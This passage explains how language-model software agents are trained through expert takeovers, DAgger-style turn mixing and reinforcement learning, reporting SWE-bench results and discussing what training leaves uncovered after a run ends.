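For software agents, a stronger model can serve as a cheaper expert. It can take over from a weaker one at any hour, and tests can check the result. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model start repairing a software bug, then switched to an expert at a random turn, up to the thirtieth. The expert received the student's whole history, presented as its own. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert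 then found it, repaired it and submitted the repair.

The researchers kept only runs whose repairs passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part. The student had 32 billion parameters and had already been trained on 2,000 complete runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that point it solved 31.2% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Training on a further 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on 2,000 complete runs plus 961 takeovers raised it to 40.0%.

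The total number of runs was nearly the same, so the comparison between the two kinds of data is fair. The difference is only 20 problems out of 500, so chance could explain some of it, but a smaller student model with 7 billion parameters also gained more from takeovers than from complete expert runs.

Including the student's own turns in the training cancelled nearly all of the benefit for the larger model, which then scored 31.8%. Training it only on its own successful runs made it considerably worse. Ye and colleagues' models could safely practise writing the wrong starts, but those errors were random, brief and immediately withdrawn. A student agent has habits, such as repeatedly rereading the same file, and a run that passes its tests can still be full of them. When Lauffer and colleagues stopped filtering out very repetitive runs, which made up under 4% of the total, the score dropped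 from 40.0% to 36.4%.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At every turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the student is chosen more often as training goes on. The student always learns from the teacher's answer for that turn, whichever of them acts.

Li and colleagues compared this with several alternatives, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher and students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies probabilities for text the student writes. The scores are for 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

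| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher take turns at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Both methods that mixed the two models did better than copying. The datasets differed in more than whether they contained the student's states, because the copied runs had all passed their tests. But another measurement supports the explanation that copying did worse because its data lacked those states. Li and colleagues compared the student's predictions with the teacher's in situations the student had reached. The predictions stayed close when the student trained on mixed runs, but with copying they became closer and then diverged again as training continued.

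The figures for reinforcement learning are weak evidence about that method, because it used only 293 tasks while the others drew on 2,338. Li and colleagues also avoid comparing it directly with the others in their analysis of training data.

Their results also show how much an agent can gain from depicted endings. The 4B student submitted a repair in 52% of tasks before training and 98% after copying the teacher. Dividing solved tasks by submissions gives a success rate of 21% before and 23% after, so most of the improvement coincided with learning to finish and submit the work. Taking turns with the teacher raised that rate to 28%. The comparison is rough because a student that submits more often also submits repairs for harder problems.

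Both methods need a good enough teacher. Li and colleagues need the teacher's answer at every turn, including the turns it doesn't play. Lauffer and colleagues need it only from the takeover onwards, but they discard every run that fails its tests. On a harder set of problems, only 12% of their takeovers ended in a working repair.

### What reinforcement learning reaches

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the actions in better attempts more likely. The model therefore trains in states it reached itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. Developers now train most leading models this way on tasks such as mathematics and programming, so what people wrote down does not fully explain how these models behave.

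Qin and colleagues showed that a model can go beyond its records. They further trained the Countdown model that had copied an inefficient search, using reinforcement learning on the same problems. It then solved nearly 70% of new problems, while the program it had imitated solved 57%. The order in which it tried combinations also became less like the program's. Gandhi and colleagues saw smaller gains of 5 to 6 points, and their improved models solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 original search strategies had solved.

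The earlier training on search records still mattered. When Qin and colleagues gave the solutions-only model the same further training, it answered correctly more often on the first attempt, but its attempts became so alike that making more of them hardly helped. The model trained on searches improved whether it had a little computation or a lot. Reinforcement learning strengthens things a model already does at least occasionally, and training on searches had given that model more behaviors to strengthen.

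A simple calculation shows why reaching a state is not enough. Many systems, including the one in both Qin's and Li's comparisons, make a group of attempts at each task and score each attempt against the group's average. If all of them fail, every attempt is exactly average and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose the group has eight attempts and the model recovers from a certain kind of mistake with probability *r*. The chance that at least one attempt recovers is

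1 − (1 − *r*)⁸.

For *r* = 10% this is 57%, and for *r* = 1% it is about 8%. A model that never recovers is never rewarded for a recovery, however often it reaches the failed state. An expert's example, or a few pages depicting recoveries in the pretraining data, could raise *r* enough for reinforcement learning to increase it further.

So the lack of a depiction is a weaker explanation for failures that a model often meets in graded training and sometimes recovers from. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning models did not become less accurate when their earlier answers were wrong. The explanation remains plausible for situations that never come up in that training, or in which the model hardly ever does the right thing by chance.

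### After the grade

Such training may never cover the time after a task has ended. In the set-up that Li and colleagues describe, a program scores each run 0 or 1 after it ends. If the run stops at step *T*, the training update is a sum over steps 1 to *T*. Each term makes the action at that step more or less likely, depending on the score. The sum has no term for step *T* + 1 because the run had already stopped.

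A model therefore seems to get no direct practice in what happens after the point where its training runs end. For example, a run might end when an agent has repaired a program, reported success and received its score. In use, the owner might reply an hour later that the repair has broken something else, or might leave the agent running with nothing more to do. The training run included neither situation. A robot would likewise get no practice in what follows if its training run stopped when the cup it was placing touched the shelf. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of these studies tested how models behave after the point where their training runs ended.

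This argument has limits. Training updates the same network that the model uses after a task ends, so its behaviour there can improve or worsen even without practice. An angry reply about a broken repair also resembles an ordinary request to fix a bug, which training covers well. Developers also choose where runs end. A simulated customer who answers "it still doesn't work" extends the run past the agent's first claim of success, and *RoboFailAtlas* extends a robot's run slightly past the end of the task by requiring a stack to stay up for three seconds. The companies that make the leading models publish too little about their training tasks for outsiders to know how common such extensions are.

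*RaC* shows that ending a recording early can be sensible. It stops recording after each rescue because what follows would come from a mixture of human and robot behaviour that the robot will never encounter when acting alone. Later rounds cover the later parts of the task, when the policy reaches them by itself. But no later round covers the time after the final part, when the shirt is already on the rack.

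Before a run ends, the agent does reach the moment when the repair works and the temporary files are still there, but the grader may not reward follow-through. If the grader only runs tests, an agent that deletes the files earns the same score as one that leaves them, so training doesn't favour tidying up and may even discourage it. One of the rewards Gandhi and colleagues used depended on an answer's length as well as its correctness, which is a natural way to get shorter searches. In a software agent, a reward for brevity would also penalise rereading the changed file, running one more check or writing down what was left undone, unless the grader gave credit for those steps.
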